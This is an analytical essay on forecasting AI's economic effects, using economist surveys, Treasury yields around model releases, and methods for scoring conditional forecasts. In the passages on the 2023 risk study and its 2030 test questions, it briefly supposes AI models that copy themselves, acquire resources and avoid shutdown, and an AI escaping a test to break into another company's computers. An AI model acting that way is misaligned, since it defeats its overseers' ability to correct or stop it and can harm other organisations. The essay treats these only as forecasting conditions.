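The 2.3% is approximate because the law holds for averages, but the published growth figures are medians. If an economist thinks growth of 2%, 3% and 13% equally likely after rapid progress, her median is 3% but her average is 6%. Taking the median across economists can create a further gap. The medians may therefore not add up exactly even if every economist was consistent.

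Karger and colleagues ran coherence checks on the answers and tested how much their results depended on those checks. They also used the law of total probability to infer each person's forecast for slow and moderate progress combined, which let them measure the sources of disagreement. In their example, forecaster A gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects growth of 8% with it and 2% without it. Forecaster B gives it a 10% chance and expects 6% and 2.4%. Their overall forecasts differ, at 4.4% and about 2.8%, mainly because they disagree about how likely rapid progress is.

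Among the real participants, disagreement about which scenario would occur accounted for 0.3% of the total variance (the average squared distance from the mean) for growth in 2030, and disagreement about growth within each scenario accounted for 16.1%. Most of the rest presumably came from each forecaster's own uncertainty. However, two people who both chose "rapid" may have imagined different AI systems, so part of the 16.1% could be disagreement about AI progress.

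The superforecaster Peter McCluskey took part and disagreed strongly with the consensus. In *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (Bayesian Investor, 2026), he reports a 49% chance of rapid progress and growth of 32% a year. He gave both forecasts in answer to equivalent questions in a sister survey, where the growth question covered 2030 to 2050.

Convincing the economists that AI will advance quickly would barely change their growth forecasts unless they also changed their minds about what such AI would do. If they adopted his probability of rapid progress but still expected 3.5% growth in that scenario, their overall forecast would rise only from 2.5% to 2.9%. If they instead kept their own 14% probability and adopted his forecast of 32% growth in that scenario, it would rise to 6.5%.

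### Bottlenecks or a failure of imagination

According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the economists expected so little partly because electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity after they came into wide use. They also said that power plants and data centres take years to build, and that some industries will still need human workers. An ageing population, less immigration and trade wars could offset some of the gains. Several also pointed out that no developed country has ever sustained double-digit growth.

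These are good reasons to expect modest growth in 2030, when even the rapid scenario would have had almost no time to affect the economy. McCluskey accepts that his disagreement about 2030 may be largely about how fast companies adopt AI, and he doesn't expect obvious effects on the whole economy until about 2030.

These reasons are weaker for 2050, because companies would have had 20 years to adopt AI by then. In the rapid scenario, robots could already do every job in an automated factory, which should make it easier to build power plants and more robots. Bayesian Investor compares human-level AI to rapid population growth, since both add workers. McCluskey also thinks historical adoption rates will stop mattering once AI systems can run new companies, because those companies won't have to wait for older ones to change.

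McCluskey suspects that many participants imagined AI progress stopping soon after 2030. One economist expected growth to fall once industries had fully adopted the technology. That could explain low growth just before 2050 if there had been a boom earlier. The survey would have missed the boom because it asked only about 2030 and 2050. But McCluskey doubts that growth would return to normal if AI had removed the shortage of workers.

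Another economist entered 20% growth for a "material utopia" and admitted that such numbers become "somewhat meaningless". This person had at least considered an extreme outcome, but had not tried to estimate it carefully.

An older survey of AI experts, mentioned in a discussion under *The case for AGI by 2030*, provides similar evidence. The experts gave a 25% chance that AI would be able to do all tasks better than people by 2032, but expected automating all jobs to take much longer. One participant thought the experts probably hadn't considered the question very carefully. He also offered another possible explanation, that customers may prefer a human in some jobs even when a machine is better.

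McCluskey's own forecast is also hard to accept. Twenty years of 32% growth would make the US economy about 258 times as large, compared with 1.6 times at 2.5% growth. He reasons that factories can expand output by well over 20% a year, so robots could multiply quickly. But factories that expand that fast usually get their materials and energy from the rest of the economy, and under his forecast those supplies would have to grow nearly as fast.

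His range hardly overlaps with the consensus, so at least one side is far too confident. He gave growth below 11% only a 10% chance, while the median economist and the median superforecaster each gave growth above 5% only a 10% chance.

The AI experts in the survey were closer to the economists than to McCluskey. They forecast 5.3% growth in 2050 if AI progress is rapid. McCluskey wonders whether only employees who had seen little effect from AI answered. The organisers listed 2,209 people in the AI industry, and he says that 30 took part. With a response rate of about 1%, this kind of bias is possible, but we can't infer its direction from the rate.

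Metaculus forecasters expect the world economy to grow 7.4%, which is between the two sides' forecasts, but they expect more people to stop working than the economists do. In the rapid scenario, the economists expected 55% of American adults to be working or looking for work in 2050, down from 62.6% in 2025, and attributed about half of the fall to AI. With 6% of those people unemployed, about 52% of adults would have a job, compared with 39.7% in the Metaculus forecast.

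The economists' 2.5% for 2030 is easy to defend, but their 3.5% for the late 2040s looks too low for the world they were asked to imagine. Expensive chips or a lack of electricity could hold growth down for a while, but cheap machines that outperform people at most work should eventually help remove those limits. So at least part of the modest forecast seems to come from people not fully working out what such a world would imply. Growth might also become a poor measure of how much AI has changed the world. Some participants who expected the fastest growth doubted that official figures would include production in space, or that the United States would still exist.

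## What interest rates say about expected AI progress

The interest people demand for lending money for 30 years offers another check on what they expect from AI. Unlike economists who answer a survey about growth in 2050, these lenders can lose a lot of money if they are wrong. The US government borrows by selling bonds called Treasuries. On one type, TIPS, the payments rise with consumer prices, so the yield (the yearly return to someone who holds the bond to the end) is a real interest rate, or one measured after inflation.

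Bonds avoid several weaknesses of small prediction markets. A few enthusiasts can't move the price of a Treasury far, and nobody has to decide whether AGI has arrived. The long wait doesn't distort the price either, because a bond's yield compensates investors for waiting. But a Treasury pays the same whatever happens to AI, so inferring investors' beliefs about AI from its yield requires a theory linking the two.

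### Why both growth and doom should raise rates

One person who borrows because she expects the world to end has no effect on interest rates. If millions of people did the same, or just stopped saving, lenders could charge more. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that expecting a boom would have the same effect, because people who expect to be rich also have less reason to save. In its simplest form the argument is

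*r* ≈ *ρ* + *γg* + *δ*

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is impatience, *g* is expected yearly growth in consumption and *δ* is the yearly risk of extinction. *γ* measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. With logarithmic utility, *γ* is 1.

If impatience is 1%, *γ* is 1, growth is 2% and there is no risk of extinction, the interest rate is 3%. Chow and colleagues define aligned transformative AI as technology that makes the world economy grow by more than 30% a year. If everyone were sure of 30% growth over the next year, the one-year rate would be about 31%. If they instead expected 2% growth and a 2% risk of extinction, it would be about 5%.

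Share prices are harder to use than interest rates. Fear of extinction should lower share prices, while a boom would raise profits but also the interest rate at which investors discount them.

Chow and colleagues tested the link between growth and interest rates with inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. When real yields were higher, economic growth over the next 10 to 20 years tended to be higher. The British data start in 1985 and the rest in the 1990s, so the data contain very few separate 20-year periods. The researchers also used surveys of inflation forecasts from 89 countries to estimate real rates on ordinary bonds, and found similar results. Other economists have found a weak or even negative link, though they generally used short-term rates or other measures of inflation. None of this evidence comes from an economy growing at a rate near 30%.

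Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that the effect of economic growth on interest rates could depend a lot on the kind of growth. If AI produced a treatment for ageing that everyone wanted to buy, an extra dollar might be worth as much to a rich person after the boom as before, and she would have good reason to save for the treatment.

### Long timelines or a mistaken market

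*AGI and the EMH* (2023), an earlier essay by the same three economists, concluded from low 30- to 50-year real interest rates that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years, or investors were badly underestimating how soon it would come. The EMH is the efficient-market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect what investors can know.

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) used low interest rates as evidence for long timelines. It gave the 30-year real rate as 1.6% in May 2023. It also called a one-year rate of 1.2% "utterly at odds" with AGI in the next 20 years. This second argument is weaker because, on this theory, a one-year rate depends on growth and danger over the next year.

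Even the 30-year rate gives limited information about a possible boom. Suppose growth has a 50% chance of jumping to 30% after 20 years and otherwise stays at 2%. With the same impatience and *γ* as before, a promise of $1 in 30 years is worth 41 cents today if there is no boom and less than 4 cents if there is one. The average is about 22 cents, which corresponds to a yield of 5.1%. An infinitely large boom would raise the yield only to 5.4%, because nearly all of the bond's value comes from the futures without a boom. A 10% chance of a boom would add at most about a third of a percentage point to the yield.

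The formula isn't accurate enough to detect a difference of a third of a percentage point. Assuming no AI boom, it gave a rate of 3%, nearly twice the actual rate in May 2023. The low actual rate was therefore reasonable evidence that investors did not think a widely shared boom, or extinction, was nearly certain within 30 years, but poor evidence that they put the chance below 10%.

If investors are wrong, somebody who knows better should be able to profit. Suppose the 30-year real yield is 2%, and a trader borrows a bond that pays $100 in 30 years and sells it for about $55. If other investors agree with her five years later and the yield has risen to 4%, she can buy the bond back for $37.50, a gain of nearly $18. If they still disagree and the yield is still 2%, she has to pay about $61 and loses almost $6 (ignoring any interest on her cash).

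As with other bets on catastrophe or abundance, believers in short timelines may gain little from this trade unless other people change their minds well before AI transforms the world. Long-term rates could therefore plausibly stay wrong for years, but this isn't evidence that they are wrong. In March 2026, one of the essay's three economists was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations weren't yet showing up in interest rates, in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026).

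### Yields around model releases

Changes in yields may be more informative than their level, because interpreting them doesn't depend on the formula giving the right starting point. Traders who anticipate a change can also profit within weeks. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025; revised July 2026) covers 30 dates on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model, from the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 to that of GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

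Long-term Treasury yields fell around model releases, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and were still lower six weeks later. On a bond that makes a single payment in 20 years, a fall of that size raises the price by about 2%. Yields usually started to fall 10 to 15 trading days before a release, possibly because some outsiders had already tried the model.

Andrews and Farboodi then used Metaculus' forecast for the first general AI system to sort the releases. In 17 cases, the median date moved earlier around the release, which they counted as good news about the rate of progress. In the other 13, it moved later. Yields fell mostly around the good-news releases. The changes around the others were smaller and could easily have been due to chance.

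They tested the results in two main ways. First, they drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year as the real release dates, and checked how often these produced equally large changes. Second, they kept the real dates but shifted the yield record by up to 199 trading days in either direction, so they had to leave out releases after early July 2025. The table gives the probability of a result at least this extreme if releases had no effect, adjusted for testing many bonds. A 15-day window runs from 15 trading days before the release to 15 after.

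| Test | All releases, 15-day window | All releases, 30-day window | Good news, 15-day window | Good news, 30-day window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random dates | 3.9% | 13.2% | 0.7% | 4.0% |
| Shifted yields | 8.0% | 15.0% | 3.0% | 12.0% |

A further test compared the ranking of releases by change in yields with their ranking by change in the Metaculus date. For 10-year TIPS, the correlation between the rankings was 0.61 with the 15-day window but only 0.22 with the 30-day window. Some weakening is to be expected because longer windows include more unrelated news.

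Unrelated news is a serious worry with so few dates. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed four days before GPT-4 came out, giving investors a reason unrelated to AI to buy Treasuries. Leaving out any single date barely changed the size of the fall in yields. Without certain pairs or trios of dates, yields still fell after good news, but the result was no longer statistically significant.

Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, gives a stronger reason for doubt. He studied 47 models, 23 of them open-weight (anyone can download and run them). Yields fell by roughly 0.1 points around closed releases and rose by roughly 0.1 around open ones, so the overall effect was close to zero. He also found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus date earlier and those that moved it later, which conflicts with Andrews and Farboodi's main result. When Andrews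 and Farboodi added releases from Meta and DeepSeek, the good-news pattern remained but became less significant. The fall around closed releases looks fairly solid, but its connection with faster progress is less certain.

### How the interpretation changed

*Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025), the first version of the study, covered releases from 2023 and 2024. It used Chow and colleagues' theory in reverse, to infer investors' beliefs from yields. If yields fell, investors must have lowered their growth forecasts or assigned less probability to the extreme outcomes of "doom" and "bliss" (an economy so rich that nobody needs savings). The paper suggested that the releases might have made investors more pessimistic about AI's effects.

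In the 2026 results, yields fell most when Metaculus forecasters thought AGI was getting closer. This counts against one possible reason for the fall, that investors found the new models disappointing.

The theory also implies changes in belief that are hard to accept. By the 2026 estimates, the average release either lowered expected annual growth by 0.049 percentage points, if *γ* is 2, or lowered the yearly chance of doom or bliss by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the fall in growth would total 1.47 points, most of the 1.7% long-run growth that US forecasters typically expect. The fall in the yearly chance of doom or bliss would total 2.93 points. Since a probability can't go below zero, investors would need to have put that chance at 2.9% or more before ChatGPT, unless it rose again between releases.

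A change in the chance of doom or bliss also cannot fully explain the price changes. An ordinary Treasury and a TIPS that pay on the same date would both be worthless after either event, so if only the chance of these events changed, both prices should move by the same percentage. At longer maturities, ordinary Treasuries rose more than TIPS. By July 2026 Andrews and Farboodi were giving more weight to explanations in which yields fall even though investors expect faster growth.

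### How good news could lower yields

People may save more because they are less sure of their future income. Suppose a worker thinks AI is equally likely to raise her consumption by 40% next year or cut it by 25%. Her expected gain is 7.5%, but with logarithmic utility a dollar would be worth so much to her after a cut that she would lend at an interest rate as low as −1.3%. If she were certain that her consumption would grow by 2%, she would need at least 3%.

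Andrews and Farboodi looked for this precautionary saving in their data. If investors had become less sure of the economy's long-run growth rate, interest rates for distant years should have fallen more than those for nearer ones, because uncertainty about growth compounds over time. Rates for all the years from 10 to 20 ahead fell by about the same amount. That is evidence against greater uncertainty about the whole economy, but their model leaves out the risk that individual workers lose their jobs. The bond manager PIMCO attributes around half of the fall in long-term yields to a smaller term premium, the extra return investors require for the risk of holding long bonds. That would make sense if investors had come to value bonds more as insurance.

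In Caleb Maresca's model, AI makes the economy boom, but the investors who set the price of safe bonds don't share in the gains. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, growth rises from 2% to 11%, the safe interest rate falls to near zero, and the extra return on shares over safe assets rises from 6% to more than 20%.

In Andrews and Farboodi's account, AI moves wealth towards people who own risky assets. Other savers' wages may be worth less, so they expect to consume less even as total consumption rises. The simple formula adds 1% to expected consumption growth, so 11% growth shared by everyone would give a rate of about 12%. If the people buying bonds expect their own consumption to shrink by 1% a year, the rate is zero.

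This might also explain Björkegren's result. If investors expect closed models to enrich a few companies and open ones to spread the gains more widely, rates could fall after one kind of release and rise after the other. But neither the S&P 500 share index nor Nvidia's shares moved consistently around the releases, which is awkward for a theory about shareholders getting richer. (Share prices are noisy, and a higher required return would also hold them down.)

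A related theory is that AI's gains go mainly to wealthy households, which save more of their money and so push rates down. Faster growth could also make US government debt safer by increasing tax revenue, but the cost of insuring against a US default barely changed around the releases.

None of these theories explains why yields didn't rise after bad news. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the news may not have been bad. Around those 13 releases, Metaculus forecasters on average became slightly more confident that human-level AI would arrive before 2040, although their predicted date for the first general AI moved later.

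### Stagnation, transformation and catastrophe

Very different futures can produce the same yield. The table applies the simple formula to a 30-year bond, again with impatience of 1% and logarithmic utility.

| What bond investors expect | 30-year real yield |
|---|---|
| Stagnation, with consumption growing 1% a year | 2.0% |
| Transformation, but their own consumption grows only 1% a year | 2.0% |
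| A 50% chance of a shared boom after 20 years, otherwise 2% growth | 5.1% |
| A 2% yearly risk of extinction, otherwise 2% growth | 5.1% |

A rise in the yield from 2% to 5% would suggest that investors had begun to take a shared boom or extinction seriously, though the yield alone wouldn't show which. Heavy government borrowing could also raise yields. A low yield could mean stagnation or a transformation that mostly benefits other people. It is also compatible with a modest chance of catastrophe, since a 10% chance of extinction over the 30 years would again add only about a third of a percentage point.

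Spending on data centres may distinguish stagnation from transformation better than interest rates do. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) puts capital spending by the five largest American technology firms at $380 billion in 2025, with forecasts of roughly double that in 2026. Wachter and Wachter argue that these firms risk bankruptcy unless profits grow to match, so executives presumably don't expect AI to stall. But the spending is weak evidence of how likely executives think extinction is, since they wouldn't be alive to bear the losses if it happened.

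## How conditional forecasts can be tested against what happens

Bond yields, surveys and market prices all show what people expect from AI, but not whether they are right. Conditional forecasts are especially hard to check because the condition may never be met. If someone puts the chance of a mind upload by 2050 at 25%, given AGI by 2040, and AGI doesn't arrive by 2040, there is no outcome to check the 25% against.

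The forecasts and outcomes in this table are invented.

| Condition | Event | Forecast | Condition met? | Event happened? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete mouse connectome by 2033 | Human brain digitised by 2040 | 20% | Yes | No | 0.04 |
| AGI by 2035 | Fewer than half of US adults have a job in 2040 | 10% | Yes | Yes | 0.81 |
| AGI by 2035 | World economy grows over 5% in 2040 | 60% | Yes | Yes | 0.16 |
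| Treaty halting AI by 2030 | Mouse brain emulated by 2045 | 30% | No | | |
| AI kills ten million people by 2040 | Human extinction by 2100 | 40% | No | | |

Only the first three forecasts count. Their average squared error, the Brier score, is 0.34, worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% to every question. But one surprising outcome accounts for 80% of the total squared error, so it would be unfair to call the forecaster bad based on only three questions.

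If the last condition had been met and extinction had followed, nobody would have been left to fill in the final column.

Questions whose condition has been met can also be too easy to be useful. Forecasters on Metaculus predicted whether OpenAI would claim that GPT-5 was AGI within 30 days of releasing it. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and the question resolved "no". A forecaster who had said 2% would have a squared error of 0.0004, and one who had said 10% would have 0.01. Both errors are small, so neither is much help in judging the forecaster.

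### How many questions it takes

Suppose a group gives each of a series of events a 10% chance, and a critic thinks the true figure is 30%. Every event that happens favours the critic by 0.30/0.10, or 3 to 1. Every event that doesn't happen favours the group by 0.90/0.70, or about 1.3 to 1. If the events are independent, these odds multiply, so their logarithms add up. If the critic is right, the average gain per question is

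0.3 × ln(3) − 0.7 × ln(9/7) = 0.154

Odds of 20 to 1 correspond to log odds of ln(20), or about 3.0. At an average shift of about 0.15 per question, it takes about 20 questions to move from even odds to 20 to 1 in the critic's favour. Only questions whose conditions are met count, so if each condition has a one-in-four chance of being met, somebody has to write about 80 conditional questions to get those 20.

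Even then, a correct critic has only a 58% chance of seeing the odds reach 20 to 1, because that requires at least six of the 20 events to happen. Raising that chance to 90% would take about 60 scored questions, or 240 conditional ones.

Questions about AI are also unlikely to be independent, because one breakthrough could affect many of them at once. If each pair of questions has a correlation of *ρ*, then *n* questions are worth about

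*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones for estimating an average error. With a correlation of 0.3, 20 questions are worth only three. Adding more hardly helps, since even an unlimited number would be worth no more than 3.3. A good test therefore needs questions from different fields and periods, and not just a long list of AI benchmarks.

### Comparing forecasts before and after

Conditional forecasts can also be tested before the final outcome is known. Someone who gives B a 30% chance given A should still give B a 30% chance once A has happened. Other news will have moved her forecast in the meantime, but if her earlier forecast was sound, those movements should average zero over many questions. The test also works if A doesn't happen by its deadline, in which case her new forecast should on average equal her earlier forecast of B given not A.

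*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives forecasts that could be tested this way. The 2023 study brought together people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. A participant called Yael in the study put the chance at 22.9%. One condition was that METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down "in the wild". Yael's forecast would rise to 30.5% if this happened and fall to 19.4% if it didn't.

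Suppose METR announces that conclusion in 2028 and Yael's forecast rises to 40%. The extra 9.5 points might mean that Yael had underestimated how alarming the finding would be. But other things could have moved the forecast too:

- Unrelated news between 2023 and 2028 may have made AI look more dangerous.
- METR may have found abilities far beyond the minimum that the question required.
- The finding came two years before the deadline, which suggests faster progress than a finding in late 2030 would have.
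- Governments may have responded badly.

Asking Yael for the conditional forecast again just before the announcement would remove the first of these. Crowd forecasts have a further problem, because different people may answer the second time.

One discrepancy proves very little, but the average of many can be informative. Suppose 25 conditions are met, and the new forecasts are on average 6 points higher than the old conditional ones, with the differences having a standard deviation of 10 points. If the questions are independent, the standard error is 10/√25, or 2 points. The average difference is three times that, so the forecasters probably underestimated how much the conditions mattered.

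The test measures consistency rather than accuracy. A group that forecasts 1% before and after every event will pass it, just as traders in a self-resolving market can all agree on a wrong price.

Some forecasts made after the 2022 existential-risk tournament could be tested against new ones if AGI arrives. Hadshar reports that in a follow-up survey, 78 superforecasters gave a median 1% chance of human extinction by 2100 if AGI arrived by 2070. Their unconditional median for extinction caused by AI was 0.225%, though the two questions defined extinction slightly differently. If AGI arrived in 2031, a new forecast of 2% could still be consistent with the earlier 1%, because AGI would have much longer to cause extinction before 2100 than if it arrived in 2069. Separate forecasts for AGI arriving in each decade would have made a clearer test.

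The earlier forecast can itself be hard to establish, because people may answer the same conditional question differently when they spend more time on it. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants the same question twice, first in a ten-minute exercise and later in one that took about an hour. Participants were to suppose that AI would cause a disaster and then a much larger one within three years, with the second killing at least 100,000 people or doing at least $10 billion of damage. Those who were worried about AI gave a median 37% chance of existential catastrophe in that case when they answered quickly, but 17% when they took longer. Their median with no condition was 20% to 25% over the study, so the condition implied a higher risk in the quick answers and a slightly lower one in the longer answers. Perhaps they had thought more about how governments would react to the first disaster.

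### What the record shows

The longest-running evidence on technology bets comes from the Foresight Exchange, a play-money market that grew out of Hanson's idea. Discover's *Shares of Julia Roberts Closing Up Nine Points* reports the main result from Pennock and colleagues, which is that claims priced at 20 cents came true about 20% of the time and claims priced at 80 cents about 80% of the time. Foresight Institute's *Idea futures in Science* quotes the researchers as answering "To an extent, yes" when asked whether such prices deserve trust.

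That result shows that the prices were well calibrated, but well-calibrated prices can still be uninformative. If 30 out of 100 claims come true, a market that prices all of them at 30 cents is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.21. If a market instead prices half of them at 10 cents and half at 50, and 5 and 25 come true, it is equally well calibrated, but its score improves to 0.17 because it partly separates the likely claims from the unlikely ones. The exchange was also only about seven years old in 2001, so the claims that had come due by then provide little evidence about the accuracy of prices set decades ahead.

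The 2022 tournament provides a more detailed record. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved, on subjects including AI, climate technology and nuclear weapons. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both the superforecasters and the subject experts underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group had given to the results that AI systems achieved on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where they reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

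| Test | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

If the four results were independent, multiplying the ratios would give odds of about 65 to 1 that the experts understood AI progress better. But all four depend on how quickly the same kind of AI system improved. If they amount to one piece of evidence, the odds are nearer 3 to 1. The difference looks even smaller in Brier scores. On the Olympiad question, the experts would score 0.84 and the superforecasters 0.95, although the experts gave the result nearly four times the probability.

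Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of the educated public, but individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the current trend will continue". Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy a lot. Weak evidence suggests that these medians beat the no-change rule, but there is no evidence that they beat the trend rule.

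Forecasters underestimated progress in software but overestimated progress in heavy equipment. The superforecasters' median forecast for the carbon dioxide that machines would remove from the air in 2024 was 0.32 million tonnes, and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be cheaper than it was. Digitising a brain requires both software and heavy equipment, so if this pattern held, it would be a reason to expect more from tracing software and less from microscopes than forecasters do now. However, two climate technologies and a handful of AI tests are very little evidence for a general rule.

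The institute's newer expert panel may be repeating the error on AI. Its median forecast was that, at the end of 2026, the best model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. One model had already reached 3.1 hours by May.

### Sceptics and worriers look for a test

In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters often agreed about AI in the near future while disagreeing about extinction. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore looked for questions for 2030 that would separate the two views. They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI risk. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants argued in an online forum and in one-to-one video calls, where each had to summarise the other's position.

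The two groups' views barely converged. The sceptics' median chance of existential catastrophe moved from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts attributed the change to governments and the public taking AI risk more seriously, not to the sceptics' arguments. Each side could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main reason they still disagreed.

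The participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible test questions. Participants made quick forecasts on 33 of them and longer ones on four. The table gives the groups' median answers to some of the questions that resolve by 2030, with the chance of existential catastrophe if the event happens and if it doesn't.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Catastrophe if yes / no | Sceptics: chance | Catastrophe if yes / no |
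|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% / 23% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their estimate of the risk | 20% | 6% / 32% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Median superforecaster gives AI extinction at least 5% | 30% | 28% / 17% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Two major powers at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% / 19% | 2% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
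| AI forecasts better than a team of ten superforecasters | 33% | 26% / 21% | 19% | 0.2% / 0.1% |
| AI solves one of a list of famous open problems in mathematics | 10% | 20% / 24% | 20% | 0.12% / 0.1% |
| Enforced international pause in AI research for six months | 5% | 9% / 22% | 3% | 0.09% / 0.1% |

Learning whether people like themselves had changed their minds would shift each group's views the most. The concerned participants would be greatly reassured if AI safety researchers became less worried, but the median sceptic wouldn't react. Some popular topics were useless as tests. The median member of either group wouldn't change their forecast of catastrophe after learning that the US economy had grown by 4% a year to 2030, or that the government required safety tests for AI.

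The evaluators' finding was expected to narrow the disagreement between the two sides the most, but only slightly. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with Yael and a sceptic they call Blake. Blake puts the chance of existential catastrophe at 0.2% and would raise it only to 0.22% if the evaluators made the finding. The researchers calculate that learning the answer would shrink the 22.7-point gap between Yael and Blake by about one point on average.

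Even that one point depends on whose probability they use for the finding. Yael gives it a 31.5% chance, so Yael's average forecast after the answer is 0.315 × 30.5% + 0.685 × 19.4%, or 22.9%, the same as before. If Yael expected the answer to raise or lower the forecast on average, the forecast would already be different. Blake gives the finding only a 15% chance, and with that probability Yael's average forecast falls to 21.1%. All of the expected convergence therefore comes from their disagreement about what evaluators will find. In general, if two people agree on the chance of a near-term event, and the same person would remain the more worried one either way, they can't expect its outcome to narrow the gap between them.

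The evidence from one question can also be much stronger in one direction than the other. The concerned group's median probability that evaluators would make the finding was 25%, and the sceptics' was 1%. If evaluators make the finding, the odds shift by a factor of 25 towards the concerned group. If they don't, the odds shift by a factor of only 1.3 towards the sceptics, so it would take about a dozen independent results like this to cancel one positive finding. Either result would support one group's view of what AI will be able to do by 2030, but that group's forecast for 2100 could still be wrong. It would take about 14 independent centuries without the forecast event to favour the sceptics' 0.12% over the concerned group's 20% at odds of 20 to 1.

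### Grading those questions before 2030

Nearly all of these questions run to 2030, so most can't resolve as "no" before then, though some could become a clear "yes" earlier. The question on forecasting already looks different than it did in 2023. According to Astral Codex Ten, the best AI and human forecasters were too close to tell apart by August 2026. Metaculus forecasters gave a 95% chance that an AI would win one of the site's seasonal tournaments before 2030. Matching the median of a ten-person team is harder than matching one person, because medians are more accurate than individuals. Still, a "yes" now seems much more likely than the 33% and 19% that the two groups gave it. If the question resolves as "yes", those forecasts will score 0.45 and 0.66.

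A "yes" on mathematics would favour the sceptics by 2 to 1, since they thought it twice as likely as the other group did. Researchers at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, would have to agree that prompts to an AI had produced the key pieces of the solution, so a company's announcement of a proof wouldn't be enough. Neither group would change its forecast of catastrophe much after a "yes", so even a historic result in mathematics would be a poor guide to which side is right.

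The concerned group's 9% forecast on the pause question applies only if governments enforce an international agreement for at least six months. It doesn't apply if an AI company halts its own training for a few weeks after an accident. A voluntary halt by one company is much weaker evidence that the world can control AI, and the accident might be a reason to worry more. Similarly, an AI that escapes from a test and breaks into another company's computers may not satisfy the evaluators' question, which requires a finding that models have all three listed abilities.

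### Moving dates for AGI

In late July 2026, Metaculus forecasters expected a weakly general AI in August 2028 and the first general AI in October 2032. By October, the medians were September 2027 and November 2030, the second almost two years earlier than in July.

A forecast date would normally move later as time passes without the event. If AGI had a constant 10% chance of arriving each year, the median date would always be about 6.6 years away, so it would move a day later for every day without AGI. The shift in 2026 therefore suggests that forecasters saw something they hadn't expected, or that the people making forecasts had changed.

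A large change in a forecast isn't necessarily a mistake, but a long series of changes in the same direction would be more suspicious, because a forecaster who expects to move her date earlier next month should do it now. The dates show no obvious pattern of this kind. Around the 30 model releases that Andrews and Farboodi studied, the median date for the first general AI moved earlier 17 times and later 13 times, which is roughly what chance would produce.

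Forecasts can also be checked for moving too much. If nobody can predict the direction of a forecast's changes, the squares of those changes should add up, on average, to *p*(1 − *p*) between the first forecast of *p* and the final outcome. Metaculus' forecast for widely available life extension five years after AGI rose from 35% in January 2025 to 65% in October. Starting from 35%, the expected total is 0.35 × 0.65, or about 0.23. That rise alone contributes 0.30², or 0.09, which is about 40% of the expected total on a question that could stay open for decades. One question can exceed its expected total by chance, but if most of the questions in the series did, their forecasters would be overreacting to news.

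Some forecasts may be changing too slowly instead. In the October list, a quarter of the probability for weakly general AI fell before 23 September 2026, a date that had already passed. Some forecasters may have believed that a system meeting the criteria already existed but Metaculus hadn't yet recognised it. Others may not have updated their answers.

### Does short-run skill last?

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster with the Samotsvety group, doubts that a good short-term record helps much with long-term questions about AI. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, he points out that forecasters may learn habits from short-term questions, perhaps without noticing, that serve them badly over decades. One example is expecting little or no change, which works well until something big happens.

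His example is a catastrophe with a 2% chance each year. Suppose one forecaster says 2% every year and another says 0.1%. After 49 quiet years, the record favours the second forecaster by about 2.6 to 1, although she is wrong. If the catastrophe comes in the fiftieth year, it favours the first forecaster by 20 to 1, which leaves him ahead by about 8 to 1. Anyone who chose an adviser by track record before then would probably have chosen the second forecaster.

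The tournament results fit his objection fairly well. The no-change rule beat most individuals, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, but it would have done very badly on the AI benchmarks. The institute also found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risks. This weakens one argument for the lower estimates of extinction risk, which was that people who were good at predicting other participants' forecasts tended to give them.

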